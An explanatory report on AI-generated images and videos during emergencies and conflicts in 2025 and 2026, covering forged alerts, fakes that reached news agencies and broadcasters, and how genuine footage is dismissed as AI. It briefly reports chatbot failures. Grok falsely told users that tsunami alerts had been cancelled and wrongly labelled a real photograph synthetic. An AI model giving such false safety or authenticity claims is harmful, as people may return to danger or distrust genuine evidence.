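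Alimardani and Rigot, who both work on technology and human rights, write in a commentary that Iranians treated the Israeli notices as suspect by default. They say that after decades of official lies, part of the population also assumed its own government was exaggerating the danger from the strikes until they saw the consequences themselves. The commentary is good evidence that this distrust existed and had older causes than AI. It is weak evidence of how much the forged alerts added to the distrust, because it includes no survey, no sample of the alerts and no estimate of how many people received one.

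A forged alert can do damage even if nobody obeys it. In an invented example, a riverside town has 1,000 stormy nights, 50 of which bring a flood. The authorities warn residents on 45 of those 50 nights and, out of caution, on 95 of the 950 nights without a flood. A flood therefore comes on 45 of the 140 nights with a warning, or about 32%. If forged warnings that look the same also go out on a random fifth of all nights, residents receive at least one warning on 46 of the flood nights and 266 of the others, and the chance of a flood on a night with a warning falls to about 15%. Someone who leaves home only when the risk is at least 20% would have left after a warning before the forgeries but now stays, even though the official warnings are as accurate as before.

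A second channel that forgers can't imitate would restore most of the lost value. But Morris Dixon's advice would have been hard to follow in Tehran, because the blackout cut people off from other sources and many of them already disbelieved the official channel.

False information can also contradict a warning directly. When phones around the Pacific received tsunami alerts on 29 July 2025, AI videos of giant waves drew millions of views, and X's chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the alerts had been cancelled. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) argues that people who know about fakes may hesitate when a genuine warning comes, and that hesitation costs lives, but gives no example of anyone who hesitated. Grok's error is more worrying than the videos because people who believe an all-clear may go back to the beach. Beaty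 recommends that authorities announce the end of an emergency as deliberately as its beginning, which would at least give people a genuine all-clear to wait for.

### Reactions to the California wildfire images

The fires that broke out in Southern California in January 2025 forced more than 200,000 people to evacuate. Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public?*, studied how X users reacted to AI visuals of the fires. They searched the work of 36 English-language fact-checking organisations and found that ten had flagged a total of 83 such visuals (44 still images and 39 videos). They traced each one to a post on X and analysed the first 100 relevant comments under it, 8,300 in total.

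Of the 83 visuals, 23 were real scenes with something added, such as flames. The researchers judged that 30 of the 83 were meant to misinform, for example by showing fires in places that were not burning. In 81% of the comments, people treated the visual as misleading or warned others about it, and in the other 19% they responded to it as information about the fires.

The 81% figure is based on comments, so it doesn't show what share of viewers recognised the fakes. People who believed a picture but didn't comment were not counted, whether they scrolled on or prepared to leave. Fact-checkers had already exposed every post in the sample, and some users learned the truth from a correction attached to the post or from replies to their own comments. The researchers also didn't establish which commenters lived near the fires.

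The researchers classed any comment that expressed fear or scepticism as negative, yet only 38.6% of comments were negative, less than half the share that supposedly treated the visuals as misinformation. The published totals for likes, comments and reposts also don't match the averages for 83 posts. All three totals are consistent with 92 posts, which suggests an error in the data or the arithmetic.

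Elhosary and colleagues state that they inferred perceptions from comments and ran no survey or experiment. Some commenters worried that AI pictures would erode trust in crisis information, but the comments can't show whether any of them trusted an evacuation order less.

### What is known about behaviour

Journalists and researchers have recorded views, shares, takedowns and comments in these emergencies. They haven't compared the actions of residents who saw the fakes with those of neighbours who didn't. Claims that fakes made people flee or stay put therefore rest on a few interviews and plausible reasoning.

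View counts are a particularly poor guide to whether a synthetic video could cause harm. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 items that Full Fact had checked and that were made, or possibly made, with AI. They asked whether enough people believed each item, and whether those people had the means and motive to do something harmful because of it. They rated more than half of the 22 items with at least a million views as having little or no potential for consequences. One of their examples is the aeroplane-window video of Hurricane Melissa, which gave British viewers who believed it nothing to act on. The rating is a structured judgement made from Britain, and the video might have been rated differently in Kingston.

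The same researchers cite a 2020 study by Hameleers, Van der Meer and Brosius, which linked feeling disinformed to lower compliance with Covid-19 guidance in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. This is the closest evidence for the idea that widespread false information makes people less likely to follow official advice. However, the study predates realistic video generators and concerns months of public health rules, whereas a hurricane warning calls for one decision within hours. Existing distrust may also explain the link, since people who already distrust the authorities are likely both to ignore their guidance and to feel lied to.

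A better study would survey households in one evacuation zone soon after a disaster, ask which clips they had seen, and compare their answers with phone-location records of when they left. Even then, frightened people probably watch more storm videos and also leave earlier, so fakes could appear to make people leave sooner even if they had no effect. Researchers could avoid that problem by randomly assigning volunteers to watch either fakes or ordinary news before a fictional warning. But they would then learn only what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do in a real disaster.

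## How fabricated images reach professional newsrooms

Residents who distrust the clips on their phones can turn to established news outlets, but those outlets sometimes publish fakes too. In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition, the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related pictures from its database because it suspected some were AI fakes. They came from the Iranian photo agency SalamPix, and several outlets had already published SalamPix pictures. All the SalamPix fakes described here are still images, not video.

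### The SalamPix case

A news agency collects text and pictures, sells them to newspapers and broadcasters, and exchanges material with agencies in other countries. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), a reconstruction for the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), traces the SalamPix pictures along this route. SalamPix supplied them to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them to agencies in other countries, including the German picture suppliers dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws then took SalamPix pictures from ANP, and the magazine Der Spiegel took them from the German suppliers.

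Some of the pictures came from the Iranian state. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media outlet*, a photographer in Iran admitted putting images from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, into the agency's system without labelling them. Abaca's chief executive acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work. But state propaganda probably does not explain all the fakes. One shows a man in black with a gun, and its caption describes Iranian security forces firing on protesters on 8 January 2026, which does not serve the Guards' interests. Someone may have wanted dramatic pictures to sell, though neither DW nor The Decoder identifies who made them.

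Belga, the Belgian news agency, was the first to have doubts. Kaptur's *A Question of Trust*, a commentary for the picture trade, reports that Belga tipped off ANP, which examined the files' metadata (the details of time, device and software stored with a picture) and ran forensic tests. ANP found several signs of fakery and blocked the supplier. Belga (2025) had announced the previous July that the two agencies were combining their picture services into one of Europe's largest image banks. A fake missed in a shared image bank can reach customers in both countries, though a tip from one agency can also protect the customers of both.

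ANP warned RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the pictures on its website and in its app. RTL removed them and published an explanation identifying each one and saying why. Der Spiegel asked Neuramancer, a German image forensics company, to test five suspicious pictures. Neuramancer classified three as probably AI-generated: an Iranian aircraft carrier seen from above, the supreme leader Ali Khamenei with his son, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of the image generator Flux 2. Neuramancer found no signs of AI generation in the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls.

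Der Spiegel removed all its SalamPix pictures and promised an internal review. The three German suppliers blocked SalamPix, and many agencies sent clients "kill notices", instructions to withdraw a picture. DW searched its coverage after the first reports, took down every SalamPix picture and added a correction under each article it had changed.

These withdrawals were deliberately broad, so not all of the 1,000 pictures that ANP blocked are known to be fake, and some were probably genuine, like the schoolgirls. Removing them was still reasonable, because the main evidence that any of them were genuine was the word of a supplier that had passed on unlabelled fakes.

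### The agency privilege

German publishers may generally rely on material from a recognised news agency without checking it themselves, under a rule lawyers call the agency privilege. Courts developed the rule over about fifty years, and it is not in any statute. According to Kaptur, an outlet that takes ordinary care is not liable if the agency's material proves false. The protection ends once the outlet has concrete reasons for doubt, and the outlet must act quickly on an agency's correction.

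The rule is an exception to the press's general duty to check news before publishing it. *Allgemeine privat- und medienrechtliche Anforderungen* (2026), a set of media law lecture notes from the University of Greifswald, explains that the press must check the truth, content and origin of news with the care that the circumstances require. The notes cite a 1980 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court warned that too strict a duty of truth would paralyse the press. According to the notes, editors can verify pictures only to a limited extent, for example when the manipulation is hidden.

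If outlets may publish material without checking it, someone earlier has to check it, and German courts have put much of that burden on news agencies. *Constitutional Court Discusses News Agencies' Duty of Care* (Scheuer, 2003) describes an agency that distributed an image consultant's claim that the chancellor dyed his hair. The agency argued that it didn't have to meet such high standards of care. The courts disagreed, partly because some media pass on agency reports without further editing.

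The agencies also rely on one another. According to Kaptur, they vet a photographer or partner agency once and then treat everything from that source as verified. This saves a lot of work, but an image that appears to have passed several checks may have passed only one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose SalamPix, Abaca, ANP and RTL would each catch nine fakes in ten. If all four checked independently, one fake in 10,000 would get through. If the last three relied on SalamPix, one in ten would get through, and if SalamPix supplied the fakes itself, all of them would.

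A picture's availability from several agencies does not establish that it is authentic. An editor at Der Spiegel could find SalamPix material through three German suppliers, but all three had it from Abaca, so they were not independent sources.

The legal protection probably mattered less here than the habit of relying on agencies. According to the Greifswald notes, a person can sue over a false report only if it has harmed their own rights. A fake explosion in an unnamed street harms no identifiable person, so an outlet that published it would have faced little legal risk even without that protection.

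Agencies also distributed altered pictures long before image generators existed. In 2006 Reuters withdrew all 920 photographs by Adnan Hajj after he had darkened the smoke in a picture of Beirut. Two years later the Revolutionary Guards added a fourth rocket to a picture of a missile test, and the agency AFP distributed it worldwide. The network that spread SalamPix's pictures from the 2026 war also exposed and withdrew them, which Kaptur presents as reassuring. But DW's later search also found signs of AI in a SalamPix picture that supposedly shows a clash in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November 2022. If SalamPix supplied that picture at the time, the network took more than three years to catch it.

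Some German magazines have reportedly begun asking agencies to sign letters accepting full liability for any fake that gets through. Kaptur objects that this would give everyone else less reason to check images closely. Its author, a former executive of picture agencies, has some sympathy with the suppliers, but the objection is sound and also applies, to a lesser extent, to the agency privilege.

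### Fakes that arrive without an agency

A correspondent or an interviewee can bring a fake into a newsroom directly. On 15 February 2026 the German public broadcaster ZDF used two misleading videos in a report on US immigration raids for its flagship evening news. One was a synthetic scene of officers separating a mother from her children, with a visible watermark from OpenAI's Sora. The other was 2022 footage of a police officer in Florida leading away a teenager after a threat to attack a school. Heise's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco* reports that the New York correspondent took both from the internet while adapting an earlier report. The earlier report was accurate, according to The Local's *German broadcaster recalls correspondent over AI-generated images* (2026). ZDF admitted that the editors who approved the adapted version should have noticed the synthetic scene.

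ZDF's correction was much less clear than RTL's. Heise's *ZDF*, an early article on the affair, describes how the broadcaster blamed a "technical error" and released an edited version that mentioned only editorial reasons. Viewers could not tell which scenes were false, so they had reason to doubt the genuine ones too. ZDF's news director apologised on air two days after the broadcast, and the broadcaster recalled the correspondent that Friday.

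De Telegraaf, the largest newspaper in the Netherlands, published a fabricated selfie of "Tamara Harema", supposedly taken in a Dubai hotel room, in the same week as the SalamPix revelations. The accompanying story said she was chartering an Airbus to take stranded Dutch people home. PetaPixel's *Dutch Newspaper Ran AI Photo of Woman Reportedly Fleeing Dubai* (2026) credits the investigative group Bellingcat with exposing the fake. Bellingcat found no such flight, and the newspaper eventually removed the photo, according to Dutch News' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026).

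Kaptur cites a 2026 survey by Lars Bauernschmitt of the Hochschule Hannover, which covered 534 people in the industry. In it, 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The survey can count only the fakes that outlets later discovered, so the true share is probably higher.

Kaptur also uses the survey to argue that agencies are the part of the supply chain least affected by AI pictures, which made up 0.015% of the catalogues of twelve German agencies. But an agency can count only the AI pictures it knows about, and it would have counted the SalamPix fakes as photographs. The German Press Agency, dpa (2026), generally prohibits AI-generated photos and videos in its news, but this rule also does little to stop pictures that nobody has labelled as AI-generated.

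### Checking 140,000 pictures a day

DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026. Looking at each one for a minute would take roughly 290 eight-hour shifts a day. ANP receives around 60,000 a day from 129 partner agencies, which would take about 125 shifts at the same rate.

However, an outlet publishes only a small part of what it receives. If DW published 500 agency pictures a day (an invented number), checking each for one minute would take about one shift, and checking each for ten minutes would take about ten shifts. Volume is a good explanation for why an agency can't inspect everything it offers, but a weaker one for why outlets didn't inspect the pictures they chose.

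A minute's inspection might have been enough to identify some of the SalamPix pictures as fabricated. A street scene that supposedly showed a missile strike in Tehran has writing in no real language on a wall and a car. The gunman in the picture dated 8 January has two different shoes and is missing part of his right hand. But Baig and Kietzmann point out these faults after other journalists had raised the alarm, so they already knew which pictures to examine. A busy editor choosing an illustration has less reason to look for such faults.

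An agency could instead test its suppliers by sampling their pictures. If 5% of a supplier's pictures are fake and staff recognise every fake they inspect, a random sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time. Checking 60 pictures from each of ANP's 129 partners, at ten minutes a picture, would take 1,290 hours, or about three months for two or three people.

Sampling works badly against a supplier that includes only a few fakes. If one picture in 1,000 were fake, the sample of 60 would contain no fakes about 94% of the time. Staff will also overlook some fakes and suspect some genuine pictures. But regular sampling could catch a supplier that becomes unreliable after an agency has accepted it, which a single check at the start cannot do.

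### Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026

Verifying images matters most when few authentic ones are available, which is also when it is hardest. During nationwide protests in January 2026, the Iranian authorities shut down almost all internet and phone services, and foreign reporters could barely work in the country. On 14 January, DW's *Fact check* (2026) gave one rights group's count of at least 2,400 dead, while *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) cited rights groups' figure of at least 3,428.

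People outside the country filled much of the information gap. NewsGuard, an American organisation that tracks disinformation, found seven AI-generated videos of the protests with about 3.5 million views in total. Opponents of the government shared a video of women smashing a vehicle belonging to the Basij, the paramilitary force that helped suppress the protests. Another video showed a protester renaming a street after President Trump. Government supporters shared synthetic videos of huge rallies for the regime.

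The audience for synthetic footage is much larger than NewsGuard's total. DW examined a video of a vast crowd marching at night with phone lights, which a woman had posted on Instagram. She said she had made it with AI because the protests inspired her, and her post had more than 60 million views. Other people downloaded the video and shared it without her explanation. One copy had more than 750,000 views, with a caption presenting it as proof that the government had switched off the street lights to hide the protesters.

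Recycled footage also circulated. A video of a man pulling down a flag, supposedly at a captured Revolutionary Guards headquarters, came from Nepal in September 2025. Another clip, said to show Iranian demonstrators, came from Greece.

The SalamPix picture of a gunman is from the same month, but it reached editors through an agency. A journalist who rightly refused to use the anonymous videos could have chosen the picture as the safer option.

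### What an editor loses by waiting

An editor who holds a picture back may lose readers to a competitor that publishes it, and leaves the public with less information in the meantime. Under German law, according to the Greifswald notes, an outlet's wish to be first does not excuse it from checking. Keeping the public informed is a better reason to hurry, since rumours spread more easily while reliable outlets have nothing to show.

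Checking a picture before publishing it is worthwhile when q × s × A is greater than W, where q is the probability that the picture is fake, s is the share of fakes that the check would expose, A is the harm of publishing a fake and W is the loss from the delay. If one agency picture in 50 were fake and a twenty-minute check would expose half of the fakes, the check would be worthwhile only if publishing a fake were more than 100 times as bad as waiting twenty minutes. After a warning like Belga's, the chance of a fake might be 40%, and the same check would be worthwhile if publishing a fake were more than five times as bad as the delay. This is a good argument for ending the agency privilege as soon as an outlet has concrete reasons for doubt.

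The harm from waiting also depends on whether another image would do. An article about air strikes on Tehran can run with a different photograph or none, so holding back a doubtful image of an explosion does almost no harm. The only known recording of security forces shooting at protesters has no substitute, and the delay may matter to people who are still in danger. But publishing a fake of that kind is also unusually harmful. Mahsa Alimardani, whose work on distrust in Iran came up earlier, told PolitiFact that the regime had illustrated real deaths with fabricated images, and that exposing the fakes "now provides ammunition for people denying the actual bombing occurred".

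Withholding real footage can distort the news as much as publishing a fake. The Iranian government held its rallies openly, and state media and international photo agencies covered them, so DW found pictures of them easier to authenticate than pictures of the protests. Suppose an outlet receives 80 genuine clips of protests and 20 of government rallies, and can confirm a tenth of the protest clips and nine-tenths of the rally clips. If it shows only confirmed footage, its audience will see 8 clips of protests and 18 of rallies. Every clip is real, but the coverage makes the rallies look like the larger movement. A government that cuts off the internet benefits from this distortion even if it never publishes a fake.

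Blocking suppliers too widely has a similar drawback, because it excludes genuine images. Abaca also distributed genuine photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, which an X user wrongly called AI-generated, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*. An agency that dropped everything from Abaca because of SalamPix would have lost these photographs too.

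An outlet can also publish unconfirmed material if it tells readers that it is unconfirmed. According to the Greifswald notes, the press may report a mere suspicion on this condition. This works better for words than for pictures, because a written report can state the doubt in the same sentence as the claim, while anyone can copy a picture without its caption, as happened to the video of the phone lights. An editor who can't confirm a protest video can still report that people are sending footage from a particular city and that the shutdown prevents anyone from checking it.

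## How real footage comes to be dismissed

Real footage comes to be called fake in five ways. The party it incriminates may deny that it is authentic, or opponents of whoever published it may do so. Some viewers mistake it for a fake. An AI-altered copy can discredit the original, and someone can plant a flaw in a copy for others to find. These ways often overlap, because anyone with a reason to reject a recording can cite a bad copy or another person's mistake. Holding back a protest video because nobody can confirm it, as an editor might, is different from calling it fake.

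### Denial by the party shown

A government, army or police force, or its supporters, may dismiss real footage of its conduct as fake. On 29 December 2025, as protests over the fall of Iran's currency spread, a protester sat down in the middle of Jomhuri Street in Tehran, in front of security forces on motorcycles, and would not move. A shaky video went viral, and viewers compared the protester with the man who faced a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Supporters of the Iranian government called the video an AI fabrication, although the New York Times had confirmed the scene from several angles, according to Metodo Viral's *Netanyahu Posts Proof-of-Life Video as AI Sows Doubt About What Is Real*.

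Metodo Viral is a marketing blog and a weak source, but better evidence supports the same conclusion. *Tehran's Tank Man*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that by 30 December AFP had matched the video to a spot near a mobile phone shopping centre on that street. RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment* reports that Masud Piyahu, who filmed the scene, released a video on 1 June 2026, the day before he was due to begin a ten-year sentence. He said he had never denied filming the scene but had not meant the footage to spread. His statement is better evidence than the sentence, because a court could also jail someone for spreading a fabrication, while Piyahu had little to gain by admitting that he was there with a camera.

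A viewer learns almost nothing about whether a video is real from the denials of a government's supporters, because they would probably have denied it either way. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of every 100 clips of a crackdown are real, and that supporters denounce 95% of the real clips and all of the fakes. They would denounce 76 real clips and 20 fakes, so a denounced clip would have a 79% chance of being real, compared with 80% before it was denounced. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes much the same habit among defenders of the Iranian government, who demanded impossible proof of every killing and accepted official denials without scrutiny.

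An admission is far more informative when it damages the person making it. Iranian state television broadcast its own report, with documents, about the Kahrizak morgue south of Tehran. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), the fact-checking project Factnameh could use that report to estimate how many bodies had reached the morgue on 8 and 9 January. The report was also hard to reconcile with the belief that foreign enemies had invented the dead at Kahrizak.

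Police denials are harder to document. Adam Rose, who works on data integrity, writes in a 2026 essay for Poynter, an American journalism institute, that politicians "and even police" have learned to dismiss photos and videos as fake. Rose names no police force that did so. The closest well-documented case is from Tanzania, where the health ministry made the denial and used the word "fake" rather than "AI".

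Tanzanian police and other armed men shot at protesters after the disputed presidential election of 29 October 2025. CNN's Mezzofiore, Madowo and Davey-Attlee established this from geolocated videos, analysis of the gunfire audio, and witnesses. One video that CNN verified shows dozens of bodies covering the morgue floor at Mwananyamala Hospital in Dar es Salaam. News Trends' *CNN investigation shows Tanzania police fatally shooting protesters* reports that the ministry dismissed this footage as fake on social media and then did not answer CNN's detailed questions. The police did not respond to CNN.

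In Tanzania, as in Iran, restrictions on sharing footage gave the ministry an advantage. The BBC reported that a near-total internet blackout kept most footage offline until 4 November, and that officials threatened to jail anyone who shared videos of the protests. CNN published its investigation later that month. Government supporters then ran a hashtag campaign against the investigation and one of its reporters, Larry Madowo, whom they called "Larry Lies" in Swahili. Piga Firimbi's *How disinformation was used to target protesters, activists and journalists in Tanzania* reproduces an AI-generated still of Madowo from the campaign, so the side that called real footage fake had itself used a synthetic image.

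Leaders also deny footage that has nothing to do with unrest. When a reporter asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing an object from a White House window, he replied, "No, that's probably AI", although his press team had already indicated that it was real. According to Particle News' *Trump embraces blame AI defense as doubts over real footage spread*, he added that he might "just blame AI" if something "really bad" happened, which is an unusually open description of the liar's dividend by a politician.

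### Denial by opponents of the source

People can also reject footage because they distrust or dislike whoever published it, even when it does not incriminate them. On 28 February 2026 US strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, most of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled the photograph AI-generated.

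In India, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and supporter of the governing BJP, dismissed the same photograph on different grounds, telling followers on X that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Jha was answering a spokeswoman for the opposition Congress party, so he may have been trying to discredit an Indian rival rather than the Iranian state. The two denials contradict each other, because a picture generated by a computer in 2026 cannot be a real photograph taken in Indonesia several years earlier.

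Reuters distributed the picture of the burial site on 2 March but credited it to Iranian official media, so this was not independent confirmation. In *Mass burial of students in Iran*, the Indian fact-checking site Alt News compared a photograph of the same site, posted by Iran's embassy in India, with Google Maps and found that it showed Minab's cemetery. This ruled out Indonesia as the location but could not establish how many children died.

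Those who doubted the photograph had some reason for suspicion. A synthetic still of parents bending over body bags was circulating as a picture of the same funeral, and Full Fact reports that a British MP, Zarah Sultana, shared it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, found identical framed portraits beside two of the bodies in the image. Iran's embassy in Austria had also published a picture of a child's bloodied backpack that came from Google's image generator, according to Metodo Viral. These images were a reason to check other pictures from Minab, but they were not evidence that the graves were invented.

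Some opponents offered what looked like scientific proof. The X user who called the Niloofar Square photographs AI-generated posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly exposed them. Erfan Kouchari, a photojournalist for a state-affiliated outlet, had taken the pictures. Two specialists whom Tech Policy Press consulted thought the heatmaps did not look like real forensic output, and one believed AI had produced them. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had taken pictures of the same place seconds later from a different position, so viewers who knew of both sets had little need for a heatmap to judge whether the scene was real.

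The technique also worked against a newspaper with no ties to the Iranian state. On 9 March the New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. That day a group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted a forensic analysis that supposedly showed it was fabricated. The group had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the picture, so the analysis could not show whether the original was authentic. The claim spread furthest among Iranians abroad, many of whom disliked what the picture suggested about the new leader's support.

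### Honest misjudgement

People sometimes dismiss real footage because they sincerely believe it is fake. In May 2025 a video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering for food at a site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation outside the UN backed by the US and Israel. Social media users called the video AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist and co-founder of the company GetReal, found no sign of AI generation.

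Alimardani and Rigot argue that people were right to distrust the foundation, whose video suggested that Palestinians welcomed it at a time when they were starving and people were dying as they tried to collect its food. But people were wrong to conclude that the video was synthetic. A propagandist can film a real crowd and keep only the thirty seconds in which it cheers. Such footage is real but is poor evidence of what Gazans thought of the foundation.

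Farid found no trace of AI in the video, but this is weaker than the evidence from Minab because a synthetic clip may also leave no detectable trace. A match with other recordings from the same site would have been stronger. There is also no proof that the people who called the video fake were honestly mistaken. Nobody interviewed them, and some may have opposed the foundation strongly enough to reject anything it released. The others had good reasons for suspicion, which suggests but doesn't prove that they were sincere.

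A dismissal is more likely to be sincere when it rests on a misread visual clue. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, went online to raise money to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky decided that he was AI-generated because the English lettering on his blanket was garbled, and he spent hours defending himself as a real person. Image generators often garble text, but so do factories that print English on bedding as decoration. Suppose one in ten such fundraising accounts is invented, and garbled lettering is six times as common in their pictures as in those from genuine accounts. Seeing the lettering would then raise the chance that the man does not exist from 10% to 40%, so he would still be more likely than not to be real.

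Chatbots can wrongly identify real images as synthetic. A user asked Grok about a photograph used by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, which shows two women holding a portrait of the late Ali Khamenei. Grok answered that it appeared synthetic and added, "Real mourning looks different." CEDMO, a network of Central European fact-checkers, found in *Canadian broadcaster did not publish AI-generated image after Khamenei’s death* that the picture was not AI-generated. A post on 1 March 2026 used a screenshot of Grok's answer to attack the broadcaster, and it spread to TikTok, Facebook and Instagram.

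### Contamination by an altered copy

Contamination occurs when an AI-altered or synthetic version of a genuine recording circulates beside it, and people who learn that this version is fake reject the genuine recording too. Whoever made the fake may have meant to support the real footage. This seems to have happened after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in late January 2026.

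The genuine bystander video of the Minneapolis shooting was blurry and pixelated, and somebody used AI to "enhance" a frame of it. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) describes the result, in which one agent has no head or hands and a leg merges with a gun on the ground. Some people thought an object in Pretti's right hand was a weapon. According to CEDMO, the authentic footage, which the New York Times and Bellingcat verified, shows him holding a phone on that side.

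Senator Dick Durbin displayed the altered still in the US Senate, according to NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*. In an altered video, Pretti's gun appears to go off in an agent's hand. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) compares that video with the original and finds changes that go far beyond resolution and picture quality.

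People then began to call genuine videos of Pretti fake. NBC News independently verified three of these, which show him in a confrontation with federal agents on 13 January. IBTimes UK's *Viral video shows man resembling Alex Pretti attacking federal agents* reports that Pretti's family confirmed he was the man in the footage. LatestLY's *Did Alex Pretti Kick US Federal Vehicle* (2026) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes had also judged the clip authentic by 30 January.

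NBC News attributes the mistaken doubts about the 13 January clip to the spread of AI images, which is plausible but hard to prove. The clip shows Pretti kicking a federal vehicle, which was awkward for people mourning him as a blameless victim. Some of them might have called it AI even if no AI-sharpened images of the shooting had circulated. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, points out that despite the AI images, the bystander recordings contradicted the official accounts and forced political and institutional responses.

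#### Trump's collage of Iranian women

On 21 April 2026 President Trump posted a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release them. The collage came from Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel activist, who claimed that Iran was about to hang all eight. Someone had used AI to add black backgrounds and smooth the women's skin, but the underlying photographs were real, as Alimardani (2026) explains in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*. Accounts linked to Iran spread the rumour that the whole post was AI-generated.

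The judiciary instead called the claim of imminent executions fake news and said that none of the women had received a death sentence. Rights groups could not confirm a death sentence for seven of them, but a revolutionary court in Tehran had sentenced Bita Hemmati to death in mid-April, after the prosecution relied on forced confessions. Mahboubeh Shabani was in a Mashhad prison, and a Norwegian rights group reports that she faces a capital charge for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle.

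The day after the collage appeared, Trump announced that Iran had called off the executions. Hours later, Iran's embassy in South Africa posted eight AI-generated images of other women, joked that Iran would execute them the next day, and thanked ChatGPT. The joke depended on viewers not telling a retouched photograph of a real prisoner apart from an image of someone who does not exist.

The women's case files settled the matter. Forensic analysis of the collage could not have, because a correct finding of AI use would have supported the false rumour. On 22 April the Oslo group Iran Human Rights sent Lead Stories a summary of the case of Panah Movahedi, a kickboxer who vanished during the January protests. A week after the first post, Paternoster (2026), in *What do we know about the viral claims of Iranian protesters*, set out two rights groups' findings on all eight women. The record still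 has gaps. Alimardani writes that all eight names belong to documented prisoners, but elsewhere in the same article that six of the women can be verified as real.

#### The morgue at Kahrizak

Once a fake has been exposed, people can use it to dismiss real videos and photographs of the same event. A video of bodies at the Kahrizak morgue began to circulate on 10 January 2026, and AFP had verified it by 12 January, as Euronews' *Video of bodies outside Tehran morgue raises alarm about Iran crackdown* (2026) reports. A synthetic still of hundreds of bodies piled up in the morgue also spread widely. After fact-checkers exposed it, government supporters used it to discredit a real photograph of a young woman mourning in the morgue's courtyard. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) describes how its reporters matched a wall and a white building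 in the photograph to verified videos and a satellite picture.

The Iranian judiciary has used this method officially. Iran International, an opposition television channel, shared a synthetic video of political prisoners supposedly being moved to a Revolutionary Guards base as human shields. The judiciary correctly identified the video as fake, then used it to dismiss evidence about the treatment of prisoners in general. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, exposed a network of X accounts that promoted regime change and timed its posts to the Israeli air strikes on Tehran's Evin Prison in June 2025. The judiciary could point to this real covert campaign, which made it believable to claim that foreign enemies had used AI to make the protest videos that followed.

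### A planted flaw

Planting a flaw means altering a genuine picture so that viewers notice the fault and reject the original. In April 2024, a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza circulated with a third leg added. People shared it as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, traced it to the original, in which the man has two legs, but the altered version kept circulating.

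Alimardani and Rigot attribute the alteration to unknown actors, so the motive is uncertain. An enhancement tool rendered an agent in Minneapolis without a head, apparently by accident, and a similar tool could give a patient an extra leg. The earliest posts would be the best evidence, but nobody has published a history of them. If the first account to publish the three-legged version also mocked it as a fake, somebody probably made it for that purpose. If the first account shared it in sympathy and critics noticed the leg later, it was probably accidental contamination.

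The damage is the same in either case, and the argument critics drew from the picture fails in both. Even if a computer had invented the man, his picture would be evidence about only one patient and one account, and could not show that other people's photographs of other patients were false. A planted flaw makes viewers doubt those photographs too because they remember the extra leg and forget which picture it was in.

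### How long the corrections took

In six cases, the dates are clear enough to measure the time between the footage appearing and evidence of its authenticity becoming public. The intervals start when the footage appeared, rather than when it was denied, because few of the denials have a recorded date.

| Footage | Appeared | Evidence public | Known audience of the false claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
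| Seated protester, Tehran (video) | 29 December 2025 | 30 December | No figure | Kris Yotam's wiki |
| Kahrizak morgue (video) | 10 January 2026 | By 12 January | No figure | Euronews |
| Pretti's earlier confrontation (video) | Late January 2026 | By 30 January | No figure | LatestLY |
| Graves at Minab (still) | 2 March 2026 | 4 March or later | More than 600,000 views | Alt News |
| Crowds in Tehran (still) | 9 March 2026 | By 17 March | More than 600,000 views | Tech Policy Press |
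| Collage of eight women (stills) | 21 April 2026 | 22 to 28 April | No figure | Paternoster |

Comparable dates are missing for the Gaza aid video and the Al Shifa photograph. People went on calling the video of the seated protester AI even though confirmation of the street was available within a day. The case of the eight women took longest to check thoroughly because reporters needed information about each prisoner from a country with almost no internet access.

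Nobody measured whether a correction reached the people who had seen the false claim. Tech Policy Press judges that the bogus analysis of the New York Times photograph reached a vastly larger audience than any correction would, but gives no figure for the corrections. Kouchari's rebuttal, which put the edited and unedited versions of the Niloofar Square pictures side by side, received 615 likes before he deleted it, but likes can't be compared with views to measure the gap.

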